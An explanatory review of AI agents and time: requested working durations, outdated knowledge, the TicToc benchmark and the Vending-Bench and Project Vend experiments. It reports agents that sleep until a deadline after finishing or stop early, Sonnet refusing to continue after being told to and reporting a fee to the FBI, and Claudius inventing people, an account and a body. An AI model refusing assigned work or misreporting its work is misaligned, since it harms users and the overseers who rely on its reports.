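Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, usually after about a third of the requested time. It followed the requested time more closely on open-ended work, such as optimising an algorithm, where there is always something left to improve. Its slope was 0.77 on the five such benchmarks and 0.16 on the others. Its low score therefore partly reflects stopping when it judged the task finished. This doesn't fully explain the score, because it stopped after 61 minutes on one optimisation problem when asked to work for 150.

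Fable also tended to start counting late. In one Codex run, it had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question but thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, which was working. It treated that reading as the start of the 75 seconds and answered 15 minutes into the run.

Most of Astra's misses were small. It was late in 226 of its 247 misses, and 167 of those late finishes were on a task's shortest request, where it typically ran 15% over. On a 75-second request, finishing just 4 seconds over counts as late. The deviation of 1.18 therefore describes Astra's timing better than the 63% does.

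### Model or harness?

Fable and Astra ran in different companies' harnesses, which could have caused the gap between them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes.

| | On time | Typical deviation | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 3.14× | 0.07 |
| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 2.99× | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 1.10× | 0.92 |
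| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 1.34× | 0.78 |

Each model's slope was about 0.15 higher in Codex than in Claude Code, while the gap between the models was about 0.7 in both harnesses. The models clearly differ in how they respond to a request. Punctuality depends more on the harness, since Astra was on time less than half as often in Claude Code as in Codex. All its misses in Claude Code were late.

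The connection may account for some of that fall. The swapped runs went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers, and Astra's median step took 25 seconds there. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's question runs in Codex through OpenRouter, Astra was on time in 7, compared with 12 on a direct connection. A developer testing an agent's timekeeping should therefore use the connection and harness that customers will use.

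The study has other limits. Each agent attempted each task only once per requested duration, so a result for a single task could be a fluke, although an average over more than 600 runs is much more reliable. The agents came from two laboratories, and all ran at the highest reasoning setting with the same wording, although asking for "a full 20 minutes" may have more effect than asking for "about 20 minutes". Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so the results provide little evidence about agents that run overnight.

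### On time but asleep

An agent can finish on time without making good use of the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra ended a practical task on time. In 11 of them, Astra was still improving the result in the last fifth of the run or waiting for a program that the task needed. In 24, it was re-checking earlier work. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol ran a sleep command in 3 of its 13 on-time runs. Fable was still working in all four of its on-time runs, but four runs are too few for a comparison.

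These samples are small and come mostly from three benchmarks. When the researchers added exam questions and runs that were early or late, the 14 runs that slept made up 9% of the 158 total. Some runs waited without sleeping. On one exam question, Fable had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

It would be unfair to call all of this laziness or deception. An agent told to spend 20 minutes on a multiple-choice question has little to do after the first two minutes, and the instruction doesn't say what should happen then. The agent can either disobey the request by stopping early or wait for no purpose. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say that neither early stopping nor sleeping is evidence that an agent is evading its monitors.

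Extra time seldom raised the score. When asked to work for the longest time instead of the shortest, each agent got the same score on nearly two thirds of tasks and a higher score on only 23% to 25%, although Astra worked about 12 times longer. But many of the benchmarks grade answers only as pass or fail, so an agent that had already succeeded couldn't improve. More time could make a large difference on tasks with partial credit. In one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

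### Forecasts and estimates from newer agents

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how many minutes a task would take, then timed a separate run with no requested duration. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

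Astra was the best at working for a requested time but not at forecasting how long a task would take. This makes sense because an agent can check the clock as it works, but it can't read the length of a future task from a clock.

The newer forecasts rose roughly in line with the true runtimes, so Sol's main problem was that it consistently overestimated by a factor of about three. An earlier round of the same research shows that an average can be misleading without checking whether forecasts rise with runtimes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both predicted around an hour and a half for most jobs in which they had to rebuild a program from scratch. Opus looked well calibrated because its runs averaged 85 minutes, but GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes.

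Garikaparthi had suggested that models forecast on a human timescale. That can't fully explain the forecasts of later models, which give different estimates for people and for themselves. In one of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's preliminary studies, the older Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times longer than it would. For rebuilding the program LuaJIT, it estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work, for a person. Both estimates could still be wrong. People usually err in the opposite direction when they forecast their own work, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

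Agents found it easier to estimate how long a task had taken after it ended, as long as they could see their own records. The researchers asked them about the duration of finished runs of 23 tasks under five conditions, each with less information than the last. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Accuracy changed little when the researchers removed that tool, then all tools, and then replaced the original session with a reconstructed transcript, because the agents could still work out the duration from file dates, log entries and messages such as "Finished in 2.34s".

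The last condition removed the timestamps and other explicit time cues. Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38. Fable's and Astra's grew to about 2.6, which was 1.9 times Fable's earlier error and 2.5 times Astra's.

The time cues may not explain all of this, because the last condition also removed the agents' hidden reasoning. On an exam question, nearly everything the agent does is reasoning, so the remaining transcript would be short however long the agent had thought. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from the exam questions. Without them, the factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

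Astra often declined to answer once the cues were gone. In 29 of 46 replies, it gave no number until the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Fable withheld a number in 8 replies and Sol in none. A benchmark that scores only the final number gives no credit for declining, but "I can't tell" is much more useful to someone who has asked an assistant to time a run than a precise guess like "7 minutes 42 seconds".

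### Does reading a clock count?

Relying on timestamps doesn't by itself mean that Astra doesn't understand time, since a cook can rely on an oven timer and still understand time. But the cook could tell an hour from a minute without the timer, while a language model has only its text to go on.

That text can contain clues to elapsed time other than clock readings. In another preliminary study, the number of visible events in a Claude Code transcript correlated with runtime at 0.91, slightly higher than the 0.86 for the agents' own estimates. In Codex, the correlations were only 0.52 and 0.48. So, at least in some harnesses, an agent could make a fair guess at how long it had worked from how much it had done. Some psychologists think people judge past durations in a similar way, by reconstructing them from what happened.

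Language models also have a good deal of second-hand knowledge about how time feels. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, gave 60 people and 14 models pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked which felt longer. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either busy with chores or watching a ceiling fan. In comparisons like this, about 70% of people's answers and 84% of the models' answers chose the empty stretch of time as longer. The models leaned the same way as people on every illusion that people showed, usually more strongly. They presumably learned this from what people write about boredom and waiting, and it would not help them detect that their own tools had been running for an hour.

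Even a model with a clock may not check it in time, because it has no internal signal that time is passing. A person deep in thought may feel that it is late and look up. Fable thought for ten minutes on a 75-second question before it checked the time, apparently because nothing prompted it to check sooner. A harness could provide reminders by recording the start time and adding the elapsed time to every tool result. These wouldn't interrupt a single long stretch of reasoning, so a strict limit also needs an external timer that can stop the model.

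### What bad timing costs

A deadline sets only an upper limit on working time, while a request to work for an hour also sets a lower one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite several earlier tests of deadlines and budgets. *BATS* limits the number of tool calls an agent can make, *Real-Time Deadlines* has models negotiate under a time limit, and *BAGEN* checks whether an agent warns its user when a task is unlikely to fit the budget. *Timely Machine* comes closest to testing a requested duration, because it rewards models for using their whole budget, but its budgets last only seconds. Another test checks whether agents can tell if earlier information has expired, and they kept failing even with timestamps.

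Overruns cost money and delay later work, and they can also delay other agents that planned around the first one. When Fable was asked to spend 90 seconds editing a slide presentation, it took nearly 9 minutes in Claude Code and 45 in Codex. Stopping early costs less but can leave a task half done, as with the computer-use task on which Fable scored 36%. If the agent presents the result as an hour's work, the user may not find out that it stopped early.

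A sleeping model produces little text, so it costs little to run, but the user waits for a result that was ready earlier and may be paying for a rented machine in the meantime. Re-checking can catch mistakes, but the user pays for every token. At list prices, Astra's 666 runs with a requested duration cost about $12,000, or $18 per run, compared with about $4.50 per run for Sol.

A harness can stop an agent that runs too long and tell one that returns early to continue, but it can't give the agent something useful to do. For most tasks, a user would do better to set a maximum time and let the agent stop when it has finished, keeping fixed durations for open-ended work. The agent should also report when it finished. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not test whether agents do this and list it as a question for future work.

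## Acting on information that is out of date

An agent that can read a clock may still act on old information. A model may assume that the present is when its training data ends, and deny something that happened last week. An agent may also look something up correctly, then rely on the result after it is no longer true. Newer training data would reduce errors about last year's news, but would not stop an agent from reusing a parking report it fetched an hour ago.

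### Denying the news

On 3 January 2026, the United States struck Venezuela, and President Trump announced that the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, had been captured and flown out of the country, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. Hours later Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation had confused people. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". According to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

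The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a training cutoff of September 2024, and Wired called such answers "expected behavior". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees. For the article, researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January. It searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the article attributes the wrong answer to how ChatGPT decides when to search. Searches cost money and take time, and chatbot companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need one, but they don't disclose how the routing works.

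The correct answer on 5 January may have come from a fix, so the two tests don't prove that the routing was inconsistent. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett contacted him and found that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem. The fix may have been incomplete, though. Republic World (2026) put the question to four chatbots at about the same time and found that most were accurate but ChatGPT's answer was ambiguous.

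Marcus traces the error to the lack of a stable world model that can be revised. That may explain why a language model needs outside help with the news, but not why Claude and Google's chatbot succeeded, since they also run on language models. A simpler explanation for the difference is whether each system searched and what it found.

### Silence in the training data

A model that has no news of an event doesn't have to deny it. Suppose its training data end in September 2024 and a user asks about a raid in January 2026. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the raid happened, once the model takes into account that its training data don't mention it:

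new odds = old odds × P(no mention, if it happened) ÷ P(no mention, if it didn't)

Both probabilities are close to 1, because nobody could have reported the raid in 2024. The silence therefore doesn't change the odds that the raid took place.

A report that a president has been captured may still be unlikely given the model's older information, because foreign troops seldom capture a president and people do ask chatbots about invented events. That is a reason to search, or to say that the model's information ends in 2024, but not to flatly deny the report. CJR is most concerned that a user who already doubts a true report may take the denial as confirmation that someone has misled them.

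A filter for suspicious questions can make outdated answers more likely. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". By CJR's account, this led it to use less computing power on the answer. Major news can look like a hoax in its first few hours, so such a filter may reduce the computing power used on the questions that most need a fresh search.

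Perplexity's answer gave late 2025 as the date of its information, but only for the claim that Maduro was still president. It said without any date that there had been no invasion, so CJR is too generous in calling the answer technically accurate because it gave a date.

### Refusing to believe the year

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it was not connected to the internet at first. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He tried repeatedly to prove the date, but the model accepted it only after a Google search, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. BusinessGhana's *Gemini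 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model as then saying it had "a massive case of temporal shock".

This is one person's account of one conversation, but it shows that having the date in the context window is not enough, because Gemini had the correct year there and rejected it. Some doubt was reasonable, since users do make false claims and a model that accepted all of them would be easy to manipulate. A commenter on *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a forum post about the same habit, wonders whether it is a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions or false claims in text that the model reads. Nobody in the discussion tested that idea.

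Gemini was wrong to treat 2025 as an unlikely date. Developers release models after training them, and people then use them for months or years. A model with data through 2024 should therefore treat 2025 or later as the likely year, even without being given the date.

### What a date and a search tool can fix

A model has much less to guess when the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation, includes the date. It can then work out that September 2024 was more than 15 months ago and that its knowledge of presidents, prices and software versions may be wrong, though the date doesn't show which of those facts have changed. A date in the system prompt may also influence the model more than a user's statement does. In *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a blog post, a user told ChatGPT that the day was 22 April 2026 and that Mamdani had been mayor since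 1 January, but ChatGPT kept responding that the user was wrong. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that OpenAI's fix for the Maduro question had not removed the wider problem.

A search tool can supply recent information if the model calls it, uses the right query and finds a recent page. A model with the wrong date can fail at any of these steps. If it treats 2024 as the current year, it may not search, may add "2024" to its query, or may dismiss a page from 2026 as satire. A search tool therefore works best when the model is also given the current date.

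If the harness gives the date only at the start of a conversation and the user comes back a week later, the context window still contains the old date. It also contains last week's search results, and the model has to decide whether to repeat those searches. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes between whether a tool call is needed and whether the model thinks it is. Once a conversation contains earlier results, both depend on how old those results are.

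### A test of when to check again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents decide whether to reuse an old result or check again. It uses "temporal blindness" for an agent's failure to account for the time that passes between messages. An agent may answer from a result that is out of date, or waste time looking up a fact that hardly ever changes, such as the radius of the Earth.

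Their dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios. For each one, the researchers wrote four example conversations and GPT-4o produced 50 more in the same style. GPT-4.1 and then human reviewers removed the unsuitable ones, which left 1,864 of about 3,800. In each conversation, the agent uses a tool and the user later asks something that depends on the result. Some users repeat a question, compare two results or ask for a calculation. Others ask whether a booking still stands, or retry a booking that failed.

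Every conversation comes in three versions, which differ only in the time before the last message. The gaps depend on how fast the information changes and vary around these averages:

| Information changes | Scenarios | Examples | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly or never | 29 | Patent records, baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| From time to time | 25 | Hotel rooms, trail conditions | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
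| Within seconds or minutes | 22 | Share orders, parking spaces | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether each of the 5,592 versions called for a direct answer or a tool, with two middle options for leaning one way. Cheng and colleagues scored the choices from 0 for a direct answer to 3 for a tool call, and kept only the 3,016 versions with an average below 0.5 or above 2.5. The test therefore leaves out the 46% on which people were less sure or disagreed.

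The paper is inconsistent about which group is which. On its scale, a high average means that people wanted a tool call, and an appendix on training confirms this. But the main text labels the 1,112 versions with averages below 0.5 "prefer-Tool" and the 1,904 above 2.5 "prefer-noTool". The two labels are probably swapped in that passage, in which case people wanted a tool call for 1,904 versions. An earlier version of the paper supports this reading, because it includes a plan to collect more "prefer-noTool" examples in particular, which suggests that they were the smaller group. If only the description is wrong, the scores are unaffected, because the formula weights both groups equally whatever their size.

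### How the score works

Let a be the share of versions needing a fresh check on which the model calls a tool, and b the share of the other versions on which it calls one anyway. The score, which Cheng and colleagues call the normalized alignment rate, is

score = ½ × [a + (1 − b)]

Suppose a model calls the tool on 80% of the versions that need it and on 60% of those that don't. It is right 80% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second, so its score is 60%, the average of the two. Flipping a coin would score 50%, and so would always calling the tool, because that is right for every version in the first group and wrong for every version in the second.

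The formula can also be written as

score = ½ + ½ × (a − b)

so a model's general fondness for tools makes no difference. It has to call them more often when people think a new check is needed. A score of 65% means that a is only 30 percentage points higher than b.

### What the models did with timestamps

Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation are identical text, so a model has to treat them the same way, apart from any randomness in its output. A model could still score slightly above 50% by using the topic as a clue, but the models did about as well as guessing.

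Cheng and colleagues then put the date and time at the start of every message, and no model scored above 65%. The same figure is in the abstract of the version that appeared in *Findings of ACL*, a conference publication, in July 2026.

In a smaller first round, with 34 scenarios and 12 models, timestamps made every model call tools more often, both when people wanted a fresh check and when they didn't. The score barely changes if both rates rise together. The timestamps seem to have made the models more cautious in general, but not much better at choosing when to check. Larger commercial models improved somewhat, while Ministral-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B got worse.

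The models' main difficulty was deciding whether a hotel price or a trail report would still be good after a given time, rather than calculating how much time had passed. The researchers tested this by subtracting the timestamps for the models and adding a note such as "2 minutes passed" to the message. Most models did no better, and the few that improved gained at most 4 points.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. In the first round, Qwen-3-8B scored about the same with its reasoning mode on or off.

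Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps. Their scores fell in the longest conversations. The models may have been treating the amount of text as a sign of how much time had passed.

### Reminders, examples and training

Cheng and colleagues tested whether prompting would make models pay attention to timestamps. Telling the models that the environment might change and that they should be aware of the time elapsed had little or no effect. A longer prompt gave worked examples, including an agent that reports on snow at a ski resort. It explained that checking again is unnecessary after a few minutes but clearly better after several hours or days. With these examples, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored much higher, but most of the other models improved little or not at all.

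The improvement in o3 and o4-mini suggests that they already knew much of what they needed to about how quickly things change, but had to be shown how to apply it. It also makes the comparison with people look less one-sided. The annotators' instructions said that share prices may need checking every few seconds or minutes, while a list of UN members may stay accurate for a year. A badge on the screen showed them how much time had passed. The models had no such guidance in the main test, so the longer prompt put them closer to the annotators' position.

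For five small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues went further and changed the parameters. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one that people preferred (w) and one they rejected (l). Here one response called a tool and the other answered directly. If π is the model during training and π₀ the original model, the training measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred response:

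g = β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))]

loss = −log σ(g − δ), where δ = |S − 1.5|

The constant β limits how far the model moves from the original, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. S is the average vote on the scale from 0 to 3. Training lowers the loss by making g larger, and δ sets the target size of the shift. δ is 1.5 for a unanimous vote and 0.1 for an average of 1.6, which is almost a tie.

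The training improved the small models' choices, and Cheng and colleagues consider this kind of targeted training necessary for reliable results. They say that near-ties, where people were almost evenly split, have very little influence on it, but their formula doesn't support this. At the start of training, g is 0 and an example's influence on the model is proportional to σ(δ), which is about 0.82 for a unanimous vote and 0.52 for an average of 1.6. If the training included near-ties, the models still learned a good deal from them.

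To check that the models had learned more than the training examples, the researchers trained them on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. However, some of the test scenarios closely resemble training scenarios. The models were tested on ride-hailing after training on taxi dispatch, and on share orders after training on cryptocurrency prices. A stricter test would hold out whole areas, such as transport or finance, and use conversations written by another model or real users.

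### When the majority is wrong

TicToc measures whether models agree with human annotators, not whether the information had changed. The annotators judged invented conversations and could not look up the real hotel or parking space. They might agree that a three-hour-old trail report is recent enough even though a storm has since closed the trail. An agent that checked the report again would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

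The score also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a fact changes at random, on average once every T minutes, the chance that it has changed at least once after t minutes is

p = 1 − e^(−t/T)

For a restaurant waiting time that changes every 10 minutes on average, p is 26% after 3 minutes. The agent should check again if

p × cost of acting on an old result > cost of checking

An unnecessary check on the restaurant takes a second or two, and an outdated answer might mean a short wait for the user. TicToc also includes a monitor for intensive-care patients, where even a 1% chance that a reading is out of date could justify another check. Penalizing a model equally for unnecessary checks in both settings would prepare it poorly for hospital work.

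Some tool calls take actions rather than just look up information. In one type of conversation, the user repeats a request that has already succeeded, apparently having forgotten the first. Checking a flight's status again is harmless, but booking the flight again may charge the user twice. TicToc's two options don't separate these cases, because the annotators' instructions put checking for new information and booking a flight under the same heading. Before booking again, an agent should check whether the first booking still exists.

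### Newer models

The 65% ceiling, which Monperrus calls damning in *Coding agents sense of time*, may not hold for current models. The models that Cheng and colleagues name date from 2025 or earlier, and the best-known tests of newer agents measure something else. *Your agents are not time aware* tested how well newer coding agents estimate their own working time on long tasks. In a reply to a reader, it says that the TicToc results depend almost entirely on whether agents receive timestamps. That understates the problem, because the models still did poorly when they had timestamps, and even when the harness calculated the elapsed time for them.

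Scores may improve. GPT-6 Astra usually kept close to a requested working time when it could check a clock, so at least one 2026 model can act on elapsed time when the user asks it to. TicToc is harder in one respect, because the user never mentions time and the agent has to notice that it matters. Training may also help. Ma et al. (2026) found that models failed at a related skill, adapting their reasoning to a time budget, and that reinforcement learning improved this.

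Developers can already reduce this risk by having the harness store each tool result with its arrival time and a limit on how long it stays valid, such as one minute for a parking space or a month for a baggage policy. When a result passes its limit, the harness can mark it as expired or fetch it again before the model answers. Someone has to choose the limits, but whoever runs the parking service probably knows how fast its spaces fill up and can set the limit once, so the model doesn't have to judge it in every conversation. A sudden change can still make a fresh result wrong.

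## A language model running a vending machine

The operator of a vending machine only has to decide what to order, when to restock and how much to charge. Each decision is easy, but the operator has to keep making them for months, and each depends on an accurate picture of what has already happened. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) used a simulated machine to test whether language models can do this. Their start-up, Andon Labs, tests AI agents and later put models in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café.

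### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email. The goods reach a storage room a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they are available. A second agent, standing in for a worker on site, follows the first agent's instructions to move goods from storage into the machine, collect the cash and set prices. Simulated customers buy less when prices are high, and demand also varies with the weather and the day of the week.

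Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it receives a list of sales and any new email. The model's context window holds only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has a scratchpad and two databases for anything older. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is

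net worth = cash in hand + cash still in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price

An agent that did nothing for 100 days would finish with $300.

### From an empty storeroom to the FBI

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score of the nine models, but in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it never managed to stock the machine.

Most of the failures began in the same way. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent acted as though the goods were already in storage. The date was right, but the goods might not arrive until the afternoon. The second agent then tried to fill the machine and reported an error because the goods weren't there. The first agent only had to wait for the delivery email or check the storage room again later.

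In Sonnet's shortest run, the mistake led to others:

1. The agent treated its orders as delivered, and its attempts to restock the machine failed.
2. It took the errors for a system failure. It also wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business, whereas the actual rule was ten days of unpaid fees.
3. It searched for emergency contacts and emailed an "Executive Team" that did not exist.
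4. It announced that it was closing the business. Nothing in the simulation had closed, so the $2 fee continued.
5. It reported the fee as an unauthorised charge, and later reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime.
6. When the harness told it to continue, it refused, on the grounds that the business was dead and the FBI had its assets.

The agent never went back to work, and the run ended after 1,076 messages. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

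The daily fee was good evidence that the business was still open. But the agent was already treating the closure as a fact when it noticed the fee, so it explained the fee as theft. A "false belief" here means a false statement that an agent relies on in what it writes and does, regardless of what happens inside the model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. Models also reuse expired tool results in conversation, but this agent kept acting on the old result for months. It emailed the supplier every day and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second, although suppliers in the simulation reply only overnight. In its worst run, o3-mini assumed that goods in transit had arrived. Later it wrote that it was moving to the next day but did not make the tool call to do so, and it made no working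 tool calls for about 1,300 messages.

In another run, Sonnet wrongly blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began researching permits for a new spot. Sales were poor because it had not worked out how to stock the machine.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it found that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, so it tried again and made some sales. Comparing the two times was enough to correct the mistake, and the agent could have done that hundreds of messages earlier.

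### An average that describes none of the runs

Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person did the same job for five hours through a chat interface.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

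Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs. The other two ended with at most $500 each, so the three successful runs must have averaged at least $3,360. The overall average of about $2,200 therefore doesn't describe a typical run, and an owner couldn't tell from it whether to expect a good business or almost none.

The score also doesn't show how badly some runs went. Sonnet's report to the FBI cost nothing, and it still had $476 left, which was higher than the average for four of the other models. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, also scores separate parts of the work, because final results show little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

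The person's single run can't show how much people's results vary. They thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they tried, which is plausible but only their own estimate.

### Did the context window fill up?

Models often do worse with more text in the context window, but Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length could not be the only cause of the failures. They compared the average day on which each model's 30,000-token window filled with the average day on which its sales stopped. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.17. Sonnet's window was full by day 51, but its sales lasted until day 102. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, before its window filled on day 32.

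The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and would have filled its context window on day 111. The correlation for the other eight models is 0.81. Even that correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause failures, because a model that writes little each day both fills its window later and gets through more days before the message limit.

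Other findings are better evidence against the idea that the context window was too small. The emergency search in Sonnet's failed run came at message 190, probably long before the window was full. The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. If the windows had been too small for the task, more room would have helped.

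Forgetting could still have caused some of the later failures. Once the context window is full, old messages drop out, so an agent can lose a fact on day 51 that it doesn't need until day 102. The databases help only if the agent consults them, and Sonnet never read back any of the long summaries it wrote to its scratchpad every day.

### A real shop

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes, and email Andon Labs to ask a person to restock the shelves. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

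The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the largest drop in the shop's value. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods, including a cube. It announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

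### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

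The next morning, Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting, which also never happened, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius went back to running the shop.

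Claudius stopped claiming to have a body after it used the correct date to invent an explanation for the claim. Its notes now contained that false explanation.

Claudius's promise to deliver in person was a mistake about its own situation. The system prompt called it "a digital agent" and said people at Andon Labs could do the physical work, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake. The prompt also gave it a name, a "home office" and ownership of the machine, which in most text belong to people. These details may have encouraged the model to continue as a human character, but this is a guess. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It also notes that parts of the setup were deceptive. For example, the instructions said Claudius was using email, but it was using Slack.

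The commercial errors need a different explanation, because an agent that knows it is software can still give away a tungsten cube. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. It also blames a lack of suitable business tools. The invented payment account was also a false belief, but it did not concern the agent's location or whether it had a body.

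### What changed in phase two

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* account (December 2025) reported much better results with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The newer agent had a database of customers and orders, a browser for checking prices and delivery times, reminders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost.

Anthropic says requiring Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. The first version tended to answer a product request immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. The new instructions made it research both before replying. Its quoted prices and delivery times went up, but they were more realistic. This fits the finding that newer agents are poor at predicting how long their own work will take but do well when they can look the time up.

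The study can't separate the effects of these changes, because the model, tools and prompts all changed over the same period. The customers' behavior also changed, as Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing for discounts.

Anthropic added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to approve financial decisions, but this safeguard did little. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights, Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

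Claudius was still too easily persuaded. A staff member convinced it, without evidence, that his colleagues had all voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

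Anthropic's second account describes no new claims by the model to have a body. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, told Sky News that models once often failed to realise they were AI but now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation" (quoted in Futurism). This is his impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with Anthropic's second account.

### Newer models in the simulation

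Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the simulation harder. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and the agent has to run the machine for a simulated year. The score is the agent's final bank balance. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders, so scores aren't comparable with those from the first version.

GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, plus or minus $1,074. This margin almost certainly rules out a collapse like Sonnet's. If one run had ended near $500, the other four would have had to average about $19,300, and the margin would have been several times larger. Andon Labs says the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. In the first version, every model used tools less as time went on.

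Five runs are too few to show that collapses have become rare. If Astra collapsed in 45% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collapses in five runs.

The three models in the *AgentTime* study of requested working times rank in the same order here, with Astra first, GPT-5.6 Sol second with $9,619 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with $5,422. They differ in too many ways for this to show that better timekeeping earns more money. A bank balance also doesn't show whether a model still expects deliveries too early, because an agent that makes this mistake loses almost nothing if it checks the storeroom again that afternoon.

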